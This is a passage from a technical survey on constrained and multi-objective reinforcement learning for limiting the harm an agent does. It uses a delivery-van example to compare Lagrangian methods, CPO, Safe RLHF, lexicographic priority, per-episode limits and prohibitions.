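| 3 | 0.6 | A | 6 | +0.3 |
| 4 | 0.9 | C | 0 | −0.3 |
| 5 | 0.6 | A | 6 | +0.3 |
| 6 | 0.9 | C | 0 | −0.3 |

From day 3 the agent alternates between A and C, for an average harm of 3 and an average reward of 7.5. Harm to the residents over the first two days exceeds the budget by 6 units. The agent never makes up for that excess, but the effect of the excess on the average harm shrinks towards zero over time.

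Paternain and colleagues tested the loop on a gridworld with two bridges, where the shorter way to the goal crosses an unsafe bridge that the agent must avoid with 99% probability. The duality gap vanished when they computed the best policy exactly at each step, and closed more slowly when they took a single learning step on the policy each time. The agent learned to use the safe bridge in both cases. They then made the policy coarser by forcing it to treat groups of squares alike. The gap widened, and at the coarsest setting the agent did not learn a successful policy.

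Training a large network to completion for every value of λ would take too long, so in practice algorithms update the policy and λ side by side. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) describe in *CSPO* how λ then lags behind. Harm stays above the budget while λ is small, and by the time λ has caught up, it is often so large that the agent gives up reward unnecessarily. Their method adds a temporary extra weight whenever harm is over the budget. To avoid overshooting, this weight is smaller where a slight change in the policy changes harm a great deal. On nine simulated navigation and locomotion tasks with an average budget of 25, the method finished within the budget every time. PPO-Lagrangian, a standard primal-dual method, finished above it on four tasks, with an average harm of up to 30.5.

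### Why the multiplier does not produce the coin toss

At the optimal multiplier, λ = 5/6, A, C and every mixture of them score equally, so the agent has no reason to toss the coin. At any other λ, the best policy is a fixed route. If an engineer stopped the loop in the table and deployed the latest policy, the van would either take A every day and do twice the permitted harm, or take C every day and give up 2.5 points.

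*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this happens in ordinary tasks. In its example, an agent moving among three places must spend at least a third of its time in each of two of them and as much of the rest as possible in the third. Choosing at random between the two moves available in each place solves the problem. But if both multipliers are below 1, the best policy spends half its time in the third place, leaving only half for the two that need two-thirds between them. If one multiplier is above 1 and larger than the other, the best policy stays permanently in the place that multiplier applies to. If both are exactly 1, every policy is equally good, so no choice of multipliers singles out the solution.

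Their remedy is to make λ part of the state. During training, the agent learns what to do for every combination of situation and λ, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. After deployment, λ continues to be updated, and the agent switches between behaviours as λ changes. For the delivery agent, the trained policy takes A when λ is below 5/6 and C when it is above, and running this policy reproduces the table.

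As long as λ stays above zero, it equals η times the harm so far in excess of the budget. On day 4, for example, the van has done 18 units of harm against an allowance of 9, so λ is 0.1 × (18 − 9) = 0.9. λ therefore makes the policy's behavior depend on how much harm it has already done. Because λ cannot fall below zero, an agent that has done little harm for months cannot save up an unlimited allowance.

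Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that with this method the long-run average harm stays within the budget with probability one. The expected long-run average reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best possible, where $B$ is the largest possible difference between the harm on any step and the budget. For the delivery agent, this bound is 0.1 × 9/2 = 0.45 points, though the actual loss is zero. The proof assumes that a strictly feasible policy exists, that harm is bounded, that the measurement of harm in each period is unbiased, and that the policy used for each λ is optimal. It does not guarantee that harm stays within the budget in any particular week.

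An ordinary primal-dual algorithm could also keep running after deployment, but it would have to relearn its policy every time λ crossed a threshold. In one run of the three-place task, λ crossed the threshold after about 382,000 rounds, but the policy didn't change until about round 390,000, and the agent kept missing its target in the meantime.

Another option is to keep every policy from training and pick one at random for each episode. That is practical for three routes, but with a large network it means storing thousands of copies. In finite problems, Bai and colleagues average the occupancy measures instead, which yields a single policy. They also train against a slightly tighter budget than the real one, so that the remaining error does not push expected harm over the limit. If the delivery agent trained for 2.9 units instead of 3, it would lose about 0.08 points. Their algorithm needs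 a simulator that can sample the result of any action in any state. The number of samples it needs for an error of ε grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^5$ for the best earlier method with no violation of the budget.

### Keeping to the budget while the agent learns

Residents also suffer the harm that an agent does on the way to a good policy. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, set out to keep every intermediate policy near the budget. Their method, CPO, starts from an exact formula for how harm changes when a new policy π′ replaces the current one, π. Let $\Delta^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the cost advantage, meaning the extra harm to expect if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows π afterwards, compared with following π throughout. Then

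$$H(\pi') - H(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_{\pi'},\, a \sim \pi'}\big[\Delta^{\pi}(s,a)\big]$$

The average runs over the states that the new policy visits, and nobody has run the new policy yet. CPO therefore uses a surrogate, which takes the states from the current policy and only the actions from the new one:

$$\hat H(\pi') = H(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_{\pi},\, a \sim \pi'}\big[\Delta^{\pi}(s,a)\big]$$

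The surrogate is accurate if the two policies visit similar states, and they do so if they act alike. Achiam and colleagues prove that its error is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_\pi}\big[D_{TV}(\pi', \pi)\big]$$

where ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state, and $D_{TV}$ is half the total difference between the two policies' action probabilities. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of steps that count, appears because small differences in action add up to different states over time. The other appears because extra harm in those states adds up as well.

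Each update then maximises a similar surrogate for reward, subject to $\hat H(\pi') \le b$ and to a trust region, a limit δ on how far the new policy may move. CPO measures that distance by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A known inequality puts the average $D_{TV}$ at no more than $\sqrt{\delta/2}$, and substituting this into the error gives the worst case for every update:

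$$H(\pi_{k+1}) \le b + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With δ = 0.01, ε = 0.1 and harm of at most 1 per step, the bound compares with the greatest possible harm as follows.

| Discount γ | Excess that the bound allows | Most harm any policy can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 140 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 14,100 | 1,000 |

The bound is informative at a discount of 0.9, but at 0.99, a common setting, it allows an excess of 140 in a problem where total discounted harm cannot exceed 100, so it rules nothing out. Cutting the allowed excess to 1 would require a trust region about 20,000 times smaller, which would make learning very slow. The bound also assumes that the algorithm solves each update exactly and knows the true averages, but in practice it estimates them from samples.

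The version that Achiam and colleagues ran replaces the surrogates with straight-line approximations, calculates a new multiplier for each update, and shortens the step if the estimated harm is still over the limit. If the current policy is so far over budget that no policy within the trust region can meet it, CPO takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and reduces harm as fast as the trust region allows. The proof does not cover that step. Because CPO constrains the policy directly, it can also settle on a mixture. If the delivery agent began by taking C on most days, exact CPO updates would raise the share of A until it reached one half.

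Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots that had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or collect apples without touching bombs. Average harm settled close to the limit in every task, while a primal-dual method with the same trust region often overshot or undershot it. Setting λ to 1,000 made the primal-dual method safe from the start but could greatly reduce its reward. They also trained four-legged robots with fixed penalties. Robots trained with a weight of 1 constantly left the zone, and those trained with a weight of 5 never learned to earn any reward.

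CPO did less well in later tests by Belouadah and colleagues. It finished above the budget of 25 on at least four of the nine tasks, and exceeded it by a third on the worst of them. The theorem's bound is far too loose to rule this out. The evidence that CPO stays near the budget is therefore experimental, and it varies from task to task.

### When the environment changes

All of these results assume that the agent acts in the environment where it trained. Suppose roadworks push traffic closer to the houses and double the harm of route A to 12. A van that still chooses between A and C with equal probability now does 6 units of harm a day on average, twice the budget. If the van keeps updating λ, each trip on A raises λ by 0.9 and each trip on C lowers it by 0.3, so it soon takes A only one day in four, and average harm returns to 3. This correction requires somebody to keep measuring the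 harm, and it happens only after some of the harm has been done.

To protect residents in advance, a designer can list the environments that might arise and require the policy to meet the budget in the worst of them, while maximizing the lowest reward it earns in any of them. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the duality gap can then be positive. In its example, an agent moves between home and one other place. It earns 1 for each step at home, and the constraint sets a minimum for the discounted time it spends at the other place. At home it can stay or try to leave, and an attempt to leave succeeds with a probability between 25% and 75%. It always returns home after one step at the other place. The discount factor is 0.5.

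Reward is lowest when attempts succeed often, and time away is lowest when they succeed rarely, so the worst cases for the two occur in different environments. The paper sets the minimum time away at 1 and reports a gap of 21/22, but no policy can guarantee more than 2/9, so the problem as stated has no solution. With a minimum of 1/9, the paper's formulas give a best guaranteed reward of 1.7 and a dual value of 19/11, or about 1.727, which leaves a gap of about 0.027.

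The occupancy argument explains the gap. An agent could toss a coin at the start and then either always stay or always try to leave, which would guarantee 19/11 and meet the minimum. In a known environment, some policy that looks only at the current state has the same occupancy measure as that coin toss. Here, the matching policy depends on how often attempts to leave succeed, which the agent doesn't know. The gap therefore arises because the policy looks only at the current state, and letting it remember one coin toss closes the gap.

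Ma and colleagues note that a positive gap removes the usual proof that a primal-dual algorithm will find the best policy, though the algorithm may still find it. Their own algorithm uses no multiplier. It reduces worst-case harm while the policy is over budget, improves worst-case reward otherwise, and keeps the best acceptable policy it has found. In a gridworld where the floor became slippery after training, it had learned a longer path away from the hazards, while the non-robust version had learned the shortest path past them. Its guarantee is approximate, with an error in both reward and harm that grows with the differences among the possible environments.

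### Variance and bad episodes

A policy can meet an average budget and still have terrible days. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, instead limit the probability that an episode's total harm exceeds a threshold $\ell$. The direct way is to record a 1 for each episode over the threshold and a 0 for the rest, but if the target is 2%, only about two episodes in a hundred then carry any signal. Their method, Canary, uses the mean μ and variance σ² of harm across all episodes. Cantelli's inequality holds for every distribution with a finite variance:

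$$P(\text{harm} \ge \ell) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (\ell - \mu)^2} \qquad \text{if } \ell > \mu$$

Cantelli's inequality guarantees at most a 2% risk of exceeding a harm threshold only if the threshold is at least 7 standard deviations above the mean. If the delivery agent chooses between A and C by an independent coin toss each day, it does 300 units of harm on average over 100 days, with a standard deviation of 30. The inequality therefore requires a threshold of at least 510, although the true risk is already below 2% at 360. An agent that strictly alternated between A and C would do exactly 300 units of harm every time.

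Assuming a bell curve would give a less cautious limit, but Tangri and Calliess found that it can badly understate the risk, in one task by a factor of about two million. They compared Canary with several methods, including a version of CPO that limits the average harm in the worst 2% of episodes. They counted a run as safe if at most 2% of the episodes in the second half of training exceeded the threshold.

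| Task | Canary: safe runs | Canary: reward | Worst-2% method: safe runs | Worst-2% method: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot with a battery limit | 100% | 81 | 0% | 123 |
| Navigation around hazards | 87% | 4.0 | 87% | 6.4 |
| Crossing an icy lake | 87% | 0.67 | 53% | 0.93 |

Canary was the safest method overall, but on the navigation task the competing method was equally reliable and earned more reward. Canary also inherits CPO's worst-case bound, including the factor that makes the bound useless when the discount is close to 1.

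### Language models

Developers use the same constraint to train language models. *Safe RLHF* (2023) separates two kinds of human judgement that earlier methods had merged. Raters compare responses for helpfulness, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Raters also compare responses for harmlessness and label each one safe or unsafe. A cost model learns from both to give unsafe responses positive scores and safe ones negative scores. The language model then trains to maximise expected reward while keeping expected cost below a threshold, and λ rises and falls as in the delivery example. *BeaverTails* (2023) applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and reported higher helpfulness scores after training.

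Developers would like every response to have a cost of at most zero. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that this is hard to enforce with neural networks because it requires checking every possible response, so developers limit the average cost instead. Safe responses have negative costs, so they can offset unsafe ones. For example, one response that scores +4 and four that score −1 average zero, which meets a budget of zero. The constraint also covers only the harm that the cost model detects.

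Several successors tighten the constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one, HC-RLHF, that replaces the limit on average cost with a guarantee that holds with high probability. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares the whole distribution of costs with a reference model's and requires the new model to be no more likely than the reference to exceed any given cost. This prevents safe responses from offsetting unsafe ones, but it still permits as much harm as the reference model causes. In the paper's tests, the method improved harmlessness over methods that constrain average cost, and helpfulness remained competitive.

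Other papers apply the constraint differently. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of a moving multiplier. *Safe RLHF-V* extends Safe RLHF to models that also take images. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment* leaves the model unchanged and weighs reward against cost while it generates text. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the multiplier λ but caps it, in a test on a model with only 70 million parameters. The cap stops λ from growing forever when the budget can't be met, but a cap below the value the budget requires can leave the trained model over budget.

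## Limits that hold in every episode, and strict priority

Choosing between routes A and C by coin toss meets an average budget of 3 units of harm, but it causes 6 units on half of the days. A limit of 3 units in each episode rules out A, and the agent takes B, which no fixed penalty weight selects.

### Score the average, or average the scores

Let **G** be the outcome of one episode, a vector of reward and negative harm that varies by chance, and let $u$ be a utility function that turns such a vector into one number. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, distinguish two criteria by when the agent applies $u$:

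$$\text{scalarised expected return: } u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]\big) \qquad\qquad \text{expected scalarised return: } \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{G})\big]$$

Scalarised expected return is the utility of the average outcome, while expected scalarised return is the average of the utilities of individual episodes. The two are equal if $u$ is a weighted sum, as it is for an agent with a fixed penalty weight. They can differ if $u$ contains a limit, for example if $u$ equals the day's reward when harm is at most 3, and 0 otherwise.

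| Policy | Average reward | Average harm | Utility of the average | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Coin toss between A and C | 7.5 | 3 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

The coin toss has the highest utility when utility is calculated from the average outcome. But the average of its daily utilities is only 2.5, because its utility is 0 on days with A and 5 on days with C.

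Maximizing average utility can still allow occasional high harm. Suppose a fourth route earns 12 every day and does 2 units of harm on nine days in ten, but 20 units on the tenth. Its average utility is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, so the agent prefers it to B. Under this criterion, low-harm days can't offset high-harm ones, but a high reward can still outweigh the risk of a high-harm day. To prevent that, the designer has to give lowering the risk priority over reward or forbid the route.

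The right criterion depends on how the harm builds up. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) add a third option, which applies the utility function at every step. It suits a car that bumps into things, because many light bumps do not add up to one crash. They also argue that a single problem can need all three criteria. In their example, a company assigns three employees to three tasks involving a toxic substance. On the worst task, the most skilled employee receives a daily dose of about 17.5 and the next most skilled receives 28. The toxic response rises steeply around a daily dose of 25, so a daily criterion favours giving that task to the most skilled employee every day. Over a 30-day month, that employee would receive about 525, well above the level of 400 around which the monthly response rises steeply. Existing methods optimise for one timescale at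 a time, which Mertens and colleagues regard as a gap.

### Keeping count within the episode

A per-episode limit also means that the agent needs to know how much harm it has already done in the episode. Suppose the van makes two deliveries a day and the limit is 6 units of harm a day. The first delivery has a fixed route and does either 0 or 3 units of harm, with equal probability. On the second, the van can choose route A, B or C. It can take A if the first delivery was harmless, but otherwise it can take only B, so it earns 8.5 on average from the second delivery. A van that doesn't know how much harm the first delivery did must always avoid A to stay within the limit every day, so it earns 7 from the second delivery.

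The usual solution is an augmented state, which adds the rewards and harm so far to the ordinary state:

$$\tilde{s}_t = \Big(s_t,\; \sum_{i<t} \gamma^i\, \mathbf{r}_i\Big)$$

The running total goes back to zero when a new episode starts. (The multiplier that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues made part of the state carries over from one day to the next.)

Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent with an augmented state needs a reward signal for as long as it operates, which earlier work had missed. An ordinary agent no longer needs one once its policy is finished. Engineers often train robots using thermal cameras and motion-capture equipment to measure reward, and this equipment will not be available after training. A delivery firm would have to leave its noise meters on the street for the van to track how much of the day's noise budget remained.

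A model that predicts the missing signal only partly replaces it. In an example from the same paper, utility is the smaller of the totals on two objectives. The first step adds 4 to one of them at random, and the second step can add 4 to either. An agent that sees where the first 4 went always scores 4. A prediction model would output the average, 2 on each objective, so an agent relying on it would choose wrongly half the time and score 2 on average. It would do better with a safe alternative that gives 3 on both. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend training the agent on the model's predictions from the start if the real signal will be missing later.

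### Harm first, reward second

A designer can also rank the objectives instead of weighing them, which is called lexicographic ordering. If harm ranks first, the agent picks the least harmful policy and uses reward only to break ties. Among the three routes, it picks C.

Thresholded lexicographic ordering treats all harm up to some level $b$ as equally good. For one harm signal and one reward, the definition in Tercan and Prabhu (2024), *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, amounts to this: outcome 1 ranks above outcome 2 if

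$$\max(h_1, b) < \max(h_2, b), \quad \text{or} \quad \max(h_1, b) = \max(h_2, b) \text{ and } r_1 > r_2$$

With $b = 3$, the rule treats routes B and C as tied on harm and selects B for its higher reward. With $b = 0$ the rule becomes strict priority and selects C, and with $b = 6$ it selects A. The designer still has to decide which measure of harm the rule uses. If it uses average harm, the coin toss ties with B and C, and the rule selects the coin toss because its reward of 7.5 is the highest of the three.

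A strict ordering still determines what the agent should do when no policy can meet the limit. If the least harmful route did 4 units of harm and the budget were 3, a constrained problem would have no solution, but an agent following the ordering would take that route. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, see this as an advantage because a designer seldom knows in advance how much safety an environment allows. One of the agents in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) ranks expected norm violations first, a second measure of non-compliance next, and task reward last.

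Skalse and colleagues turn strict priority into a learning algorithm. The agent keeps a separate estimate of each action's value for each objective. In every state, it discards actions whose value on the first objective is more than a tolerance τ below the best, and chooses among the rest by the second objective. Without a tolerance, tiny errors in the estimates would break nearly every tie, so the second objective would almost never affect the choice. Skalse and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if the problem is finite, rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and τ is smaller than the smallest difference between any two actions' values.

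Nobody can usually check that last condition beforehand. For any other τ, their guarantee is that the loss on the first objective ends up at no more than

$$\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}$$

With τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the agent could do 10 units more discounted harm than necessary. The guarantee also covers only the final policy, so the agent may do a lot of harm while it learns.

Thresholds are harder to learn with than strict priority. Q-learning relies on the Bellman equation, which computes the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. With a threshold, the best action may depend on how much harm the agent has already done, so the equation no longer holds. Tercan and Prabhu found that thresholded versions of Q-learning fail on a common kind of task, in which the agent's top priority is to reach a goal and its other objectives concern the path it takes. They propose adjusting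 the policy directly instead. Each update improves the highest-ranked objective still below its threshold while protecting the objectives ranked above it.

### Penalties that grow with the harm

Under a threshold, the third unit of harm may carry no penalty while the fourth carries a very large one. A curved penalty avoids this jump. If the agent subtracts a weight $k$ times the square of the day's harm, route A scores $10 - 36k$, route B scores $7 - 9k$ and route C scores 5. B is best whenever $k$ lies between 1/9 and 2/9. At $k = 1/6$, for example, the scores are 4, 5.5 and 5. B can score highest because the last 3 units of harm on route A add three times as much penalty as the first 3.

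Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, tested several utilities of this type. One of them combines a linear reward with a squared penalty. Their best performer, SFELLA, applies the same curve to every objective and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x+1) & \text{if } x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{if } x \le 0 \end{cases}$$

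Gains count for less and less as they grow, while losses count for exponentially more. This approach was compared with a thresholded ordering on four gridworlds, with 100 repetitions of each. The scores combine task reward with a penalty for damage, and higher is better.

| Gridworld | Thresholded, while learning | SFELLA, while learning | Thresholded, after learning | SFELLA, after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
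| Breakable bottles | 1.8 | 6.5 | 36 | 36 |
| Doors | 3.9 | 4.4 | 43 | 43 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 27.1 | 28.0 | 43.6 | 43.6 |
| Box in the way | 10.8 | −10.3 | 40 | 4.4 |

SFELLA learned faster on three of the four tasks. Smith and colleagues explain that a thresholded agent ignores its task until it has harm under control. In the bottles task, where an agent that carries two bottles sometimes drops one, exploratory moves early in training can make every way of finishing look too risky. The agent then stops making progress until it explores less.

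A designer who uses a curve doesn't have to choose a threshold but still has to choose a scale for harm, and the box task shows that this choice can change the result. When the researchers multiplied the harm signal by ten, SFELLA also reached 40, so its poor result came from the units they had used to record harm. With the delivery agent's original units, SFELLA would score route A at about −400 and choose C, but if the harm figures were 0.08 times as large, it would choose B.

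### Four training methods in one survival game

In larger environments, the question is whether a per-episode objective produces different behaviour from a good average one. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, tested this in Craftax, a fast survival game in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and explores. They added three dilemmas in which harm could raise the agent's score:

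- In No Killing, cows, bats and snails are easy food, and each one the agent kills is a violation. The agent can farm plants instead.
- In Sustainability, each unit of wood beyond 8 per episode is a violation.
- In Proportional Force, the agent commits a violation if it kills a hostile creature that was more than 5 squares away.

They compared four training methods. The simplest gives a penalty of 10 points for each violation and, in some versions, ends the episode after one or several violations. The second is a sweep over five penalty weights. The third is a Lagrangian method with a budget for average violations per episode. The fourth maximises the average of a per-episode utility. If $R$ is the episode's return, $v$ its number of violations and $k$ the number allowed, the utility is

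$$u(R, v) = \sigma\big(12\,(k + 0.5 - v)\big)\,R - c\,v, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The factor σ drops from 0.998 when the agent has used up its budget exactly to 0.002 after one more violation. With $k = 1$ and $c = 1$, an episode with a return of 34 is worth about 33 after one violation and about −2 after two.

The agent observes its running totals, and its reward at each step is the change in the utility $u$ that the step causes. Without discounting, these rewards add up exactly to the utility of the whole episode, so a standard learning algorithm can maximise that utility. But Singh and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, so the sum is not exact in their case.

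The study took 183 training runs of a billion steps each, including variants and controls, with three random seeds per setting. The researchers then ran every agent without penalties, over about 2,400 episodes per setting, and counted all its violations.

All the methods produced the same trade-off curve between average return and average violations. An agent with no ethical penalty scored 37.1 on No Killing and killed a harmless creature in 95% of episodes. Every method could bring killing close to zero, but the score then fell by 5 to 6 points. Singh and colleagues expected the methods to match, because both averages are linear in the occupancy measure, the share of time the agent spends on each action in each state. A per-episode objective therefore cannot achieve a better pair of averages than weighted sums and their mixtures can.

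The differences appeared in the bad episodes. For No Killing, the researchers compared agents with similar returns:

| Method | Average return | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode utility, one kill allowed | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average budget 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

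The per-episode agent kept to its budget most reliably, though the Lagrangian agent came close. The comparison with the fixed-weight agent exaggerates the difference, because that agent earned more reward partly by killing more often. Singh and colleagues instead consider the comparison generous to the fixed weight because of that higher reward. A better comparison is with another fixed-weight agent, which earned less than the per-episode agent (32.9) but still averaged more kills in its worst tenth of episodes (1.18).

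A control experiment showed that the per-episode agent did better mainly because of its objective, not because it could see its running totals. The researchers gave a fixed-weight agent the same information. At a return of 32.5, its worst tenth averaged 1.12 kills, close to the figure for the ordinary fixed-weight agent.

The gap was wider on Sustainability. At a return of about 34.5, the per-episode agent averaged 1.14 violations in its worst tenth of episodes and exceeded one violation in 10% of all episodes. The Lagrangian agent averaged 3.73 and exceeded one violation in 55%. But one training run collapsed, and the agents had little to gain from using their budget. Proportional Force was not a useful test, because even the unrestrained agent almost never struck first.

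The per-episode limit reduced the return only slightly. With one kill allowed, the agent earned 2.9 points less than the unrestrained agent, while the Lagrangian agent earned 2.7 points less. The difference between the two reductions is well within the margin of error. This need not hold elsewhere. On the delivery routes, B earns half a point less than the coin toss. Allowing two or four kills instead of one did not raise the return, but kills in the worst tenth of episodes rose to 1.50 and 2.10, respectively.

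Three seeds and one game are weak evidence for a general claim, and discounting changed returns by up to 3 or 4 points, more than the one-kill limit reduced them. The study supports a narrower conclusion, that average violation counts can hide differences in how often an agent has a bad episode. Even the best agent exceeded its limit in 0.4% of episodes, and the researchers leave a comparison with methods that enforce a hard budget to later work.

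### When the reward gets large enough

Skalse and colleagues rank safety above reward because an agent that maximizes a scalar reward can put a less important objective first. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, make this precise for fixed weights. With λ = 1, the delivery agent takes route C, but if a customer offers 100 points for a delivery by route A, A scores 94 and the agent takes it instead. To keep the van off A, λ would now have to exceed 95/6, or about 16. The theorem of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues guarantees a sufficient weight for any one finite problem, but that weight may be too low when the rewards are larger. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) gives the condition for priority, which is that every forbidden action has to score below the best permitted one.

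In the model of Brennan and colleagues, an agent chooses between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The task stakes $u_T$ measure how much the task objective favours the first, and the conduct stakes $u_C$ how much the conduct objective favours the second. An agent with fixed weights $\theta_T$ and $\theta_C$ completes the task with probability

$$P(\text{task}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_T u_T - \theta_C u_C)}}$$

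If $\theta_T$ is positive, this probability approaches 1 as the task stakes grow, even where people never approve of breaking the rule. If $\theta_T$ is 0, raising the stakes cannot induce the agent to break the rule, but the agent completes the task at most half the time, even where people nearly always want it done.

Their alternative learns from experience. Many copies of the agent face the same situation, and afterwards people reward one of the two actions. The copies that took it multiply, and the others disappear. Such a population grows fastest if it takes each action as often as people reward it. The learned policy estimates this frequency separately for each situation. After $n$ encounters, in $m$ of which people rewarded the task,

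$$P(\text{task}) = \frac{\alpha + m}{\alpha + \beta + n}$$

where α and β describe the agent's initial leaning. The task stakes do not appear in the formula, so raising them has no effect in a familiar situation. In a simulation with 144 situations, people never rewarded the task in 60 of them. At conduct stakes of 2.5, the best fixed weights made a violation more likely than not once task stakes passed 3.4. The learned policy broke the rule with a probability of about 0.007 at all the task stakes it had met.

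Learning also has weaknesses. In an unfamiliar situation, the simplest version of the policy falls back on its initial tendency, which may be a one-half probability of breaking the rule. Later training can also undo what the agent learned. After 100 encounters in which people rewarded good conduct, 100 encounters in which only the task is rewarded reverse the agent's tendency, and a first violation becomes more likely than not after 12 of them. Small neural networks that learned from their own rewards followed the rule at familiar stakes, but broke it with a probability of 0.69 to 0.83 when the task stakes were twice the highest in training.

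With fixed weights, a large enough reward can outweigh the harm, and sometimes that is acceptable. If the 100 points are for delivering urgent medicine, the residents might agree that the van should take route A. The argument against fixed weights is strongest where people would not accept the harm for any reward, or where the reward is large only because somebody set it badly.

### What a mistaken prohibition costs

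The learned policy always leaves some probability of a violation, while a prohibition leaves none because it removes the action from the agent's choices. Brennan and colleagues compare the two over 139 encounters with the same situation. They vary β, which acts like the number of imagined past encounters in which people rewarded good conduct.

| Agent | Expected violations if people never approve | Chance that 100 copies survive if people never approve and one violation ends the deployment | Chance that 100 copies survive if people reward the action 5% of the time |
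|---|---|---|---|
| No initial leaning (β = 1) | 4.5 | below 0.0001 | 0.92 |
| Strong leaning against (β = 10,000) | 0.014 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Prohibition | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |

The expected violations are for a single copy. If the designer is right and one violation is enough to shut everything down, only the prohibition is safe. If the designer is wrong, the prohibition is disastrous, and a strong leaning against the action is nearly as bad, because the agents are very unlikely to try it in time to learn that people want it. Brennan and colleagues conclude that designers should prohibit particular actions when they are sure of the rule, and otherwise let the agent learn.

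Mistakes matter so much here because a copy that takes the unrewarded action disappears. In an extension where refusing a rewarded task leaves some copies alive, always following the rule can be the best policy even if people occasionally reward breaking it. Most delivery decisions are closer to the extension. If a van wrongly refuses to cut across a pavement, it loses 1 point and the firm keeps the van, so a prohibition on harms such as serious injury is easier to justify than it appears from the last column of the table.

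### Giving up everything for a trifle

The usual objection to strict priority is that it lets a tiny harm outweigh any reward. Suppose route C does 0.01 units of harm, and the van can stay at the depot for no reward and no harm. Strict priority keeps the van at the depot even if C would earn a million points. The problem gets worse as the number of protected parties grows. In an earlier workshop paper, *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas argue that with dozens of objectives, almost every action scores badly on at least one, so the agent would usually do nothing.

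Thresholds avoid this objection by treating all small harms as equal. With a threshold of 3, the van leaves the depot and takes route B. But the agent then has no reason to reduce harm that is within the threshold, so it would do 3 units instead of 0 for an extra hundredth of a point. Singh and colleagues dealt with this by adding a small penalty for each violation within the budget. The agent would also refuse a route with 3.01 units of harm, however many points it earned. A curved penalty removes this sharp cutoff, but a large enough reward can then outweigh any amount of harm, as it can with a fixed weight.

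The limit can also be relative. Tercan and Prabhu contrast a threshold, such as arriving within 30 minutes, with a slack, such as arriving at most 20% later than the fastest possible time. For the van, a slack of 3 units above the least harmful option works like a threshold of 3 as long as it can stay at the depot. If it has to deliver and the least harmful route does 4 units of harm, the slack permits up to 7, while the threshold still requires that route. A slack therefore permits the most harm to residents where even the least harmful route is bad for them.

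## Taxes on harm and concern for others' rewards among learning agents

Unlike residents, who can do little about a van's route, a rival firm's van can respond, and if it also learns, it will adapt to whatever the first van does. Other agents may then learn to take advantage of an agent that limits the harm it does.

Agents cooperate when they act so that each of them does better than it would if they were all selfish. Their cooperation can still harm people outside the group. An agent that holds back while the others don't may end up worse off than if all of them were selfish. A harm penalty encourages an agent to hold back, but whether cooperation follows depends on what the other agents are trained to do.

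### Two vans and a loading bay

Suppose two vans from rival firms use the same loading bay every day. Each can keep its stop short (cooperate) or stay as long as its driver likes (defect). The first number in each cell is the first van's payoff, and the second is the second van's.

| | Other van cooperates | Other van defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First van cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First van defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

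This is a prisoner's dilemma. A van that defects earns 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two vans that each learn from their own reward therefore tend to end up with 1 each, although both could have had 3 by cooperating.

The first van's reward can also include $w$ times the other van's payoff. If the other van cooperates, cooperating then scores $3 + 3w$ and defecting scores 5, so cooperating is better when $w > 2/3$. If the other van defects, cooperating scores $5w$ and defecting scores $1 + w$, so cooperating is better when $w > 1/4$. With any weight above 2/3, cooperating is better whatever the other van does.

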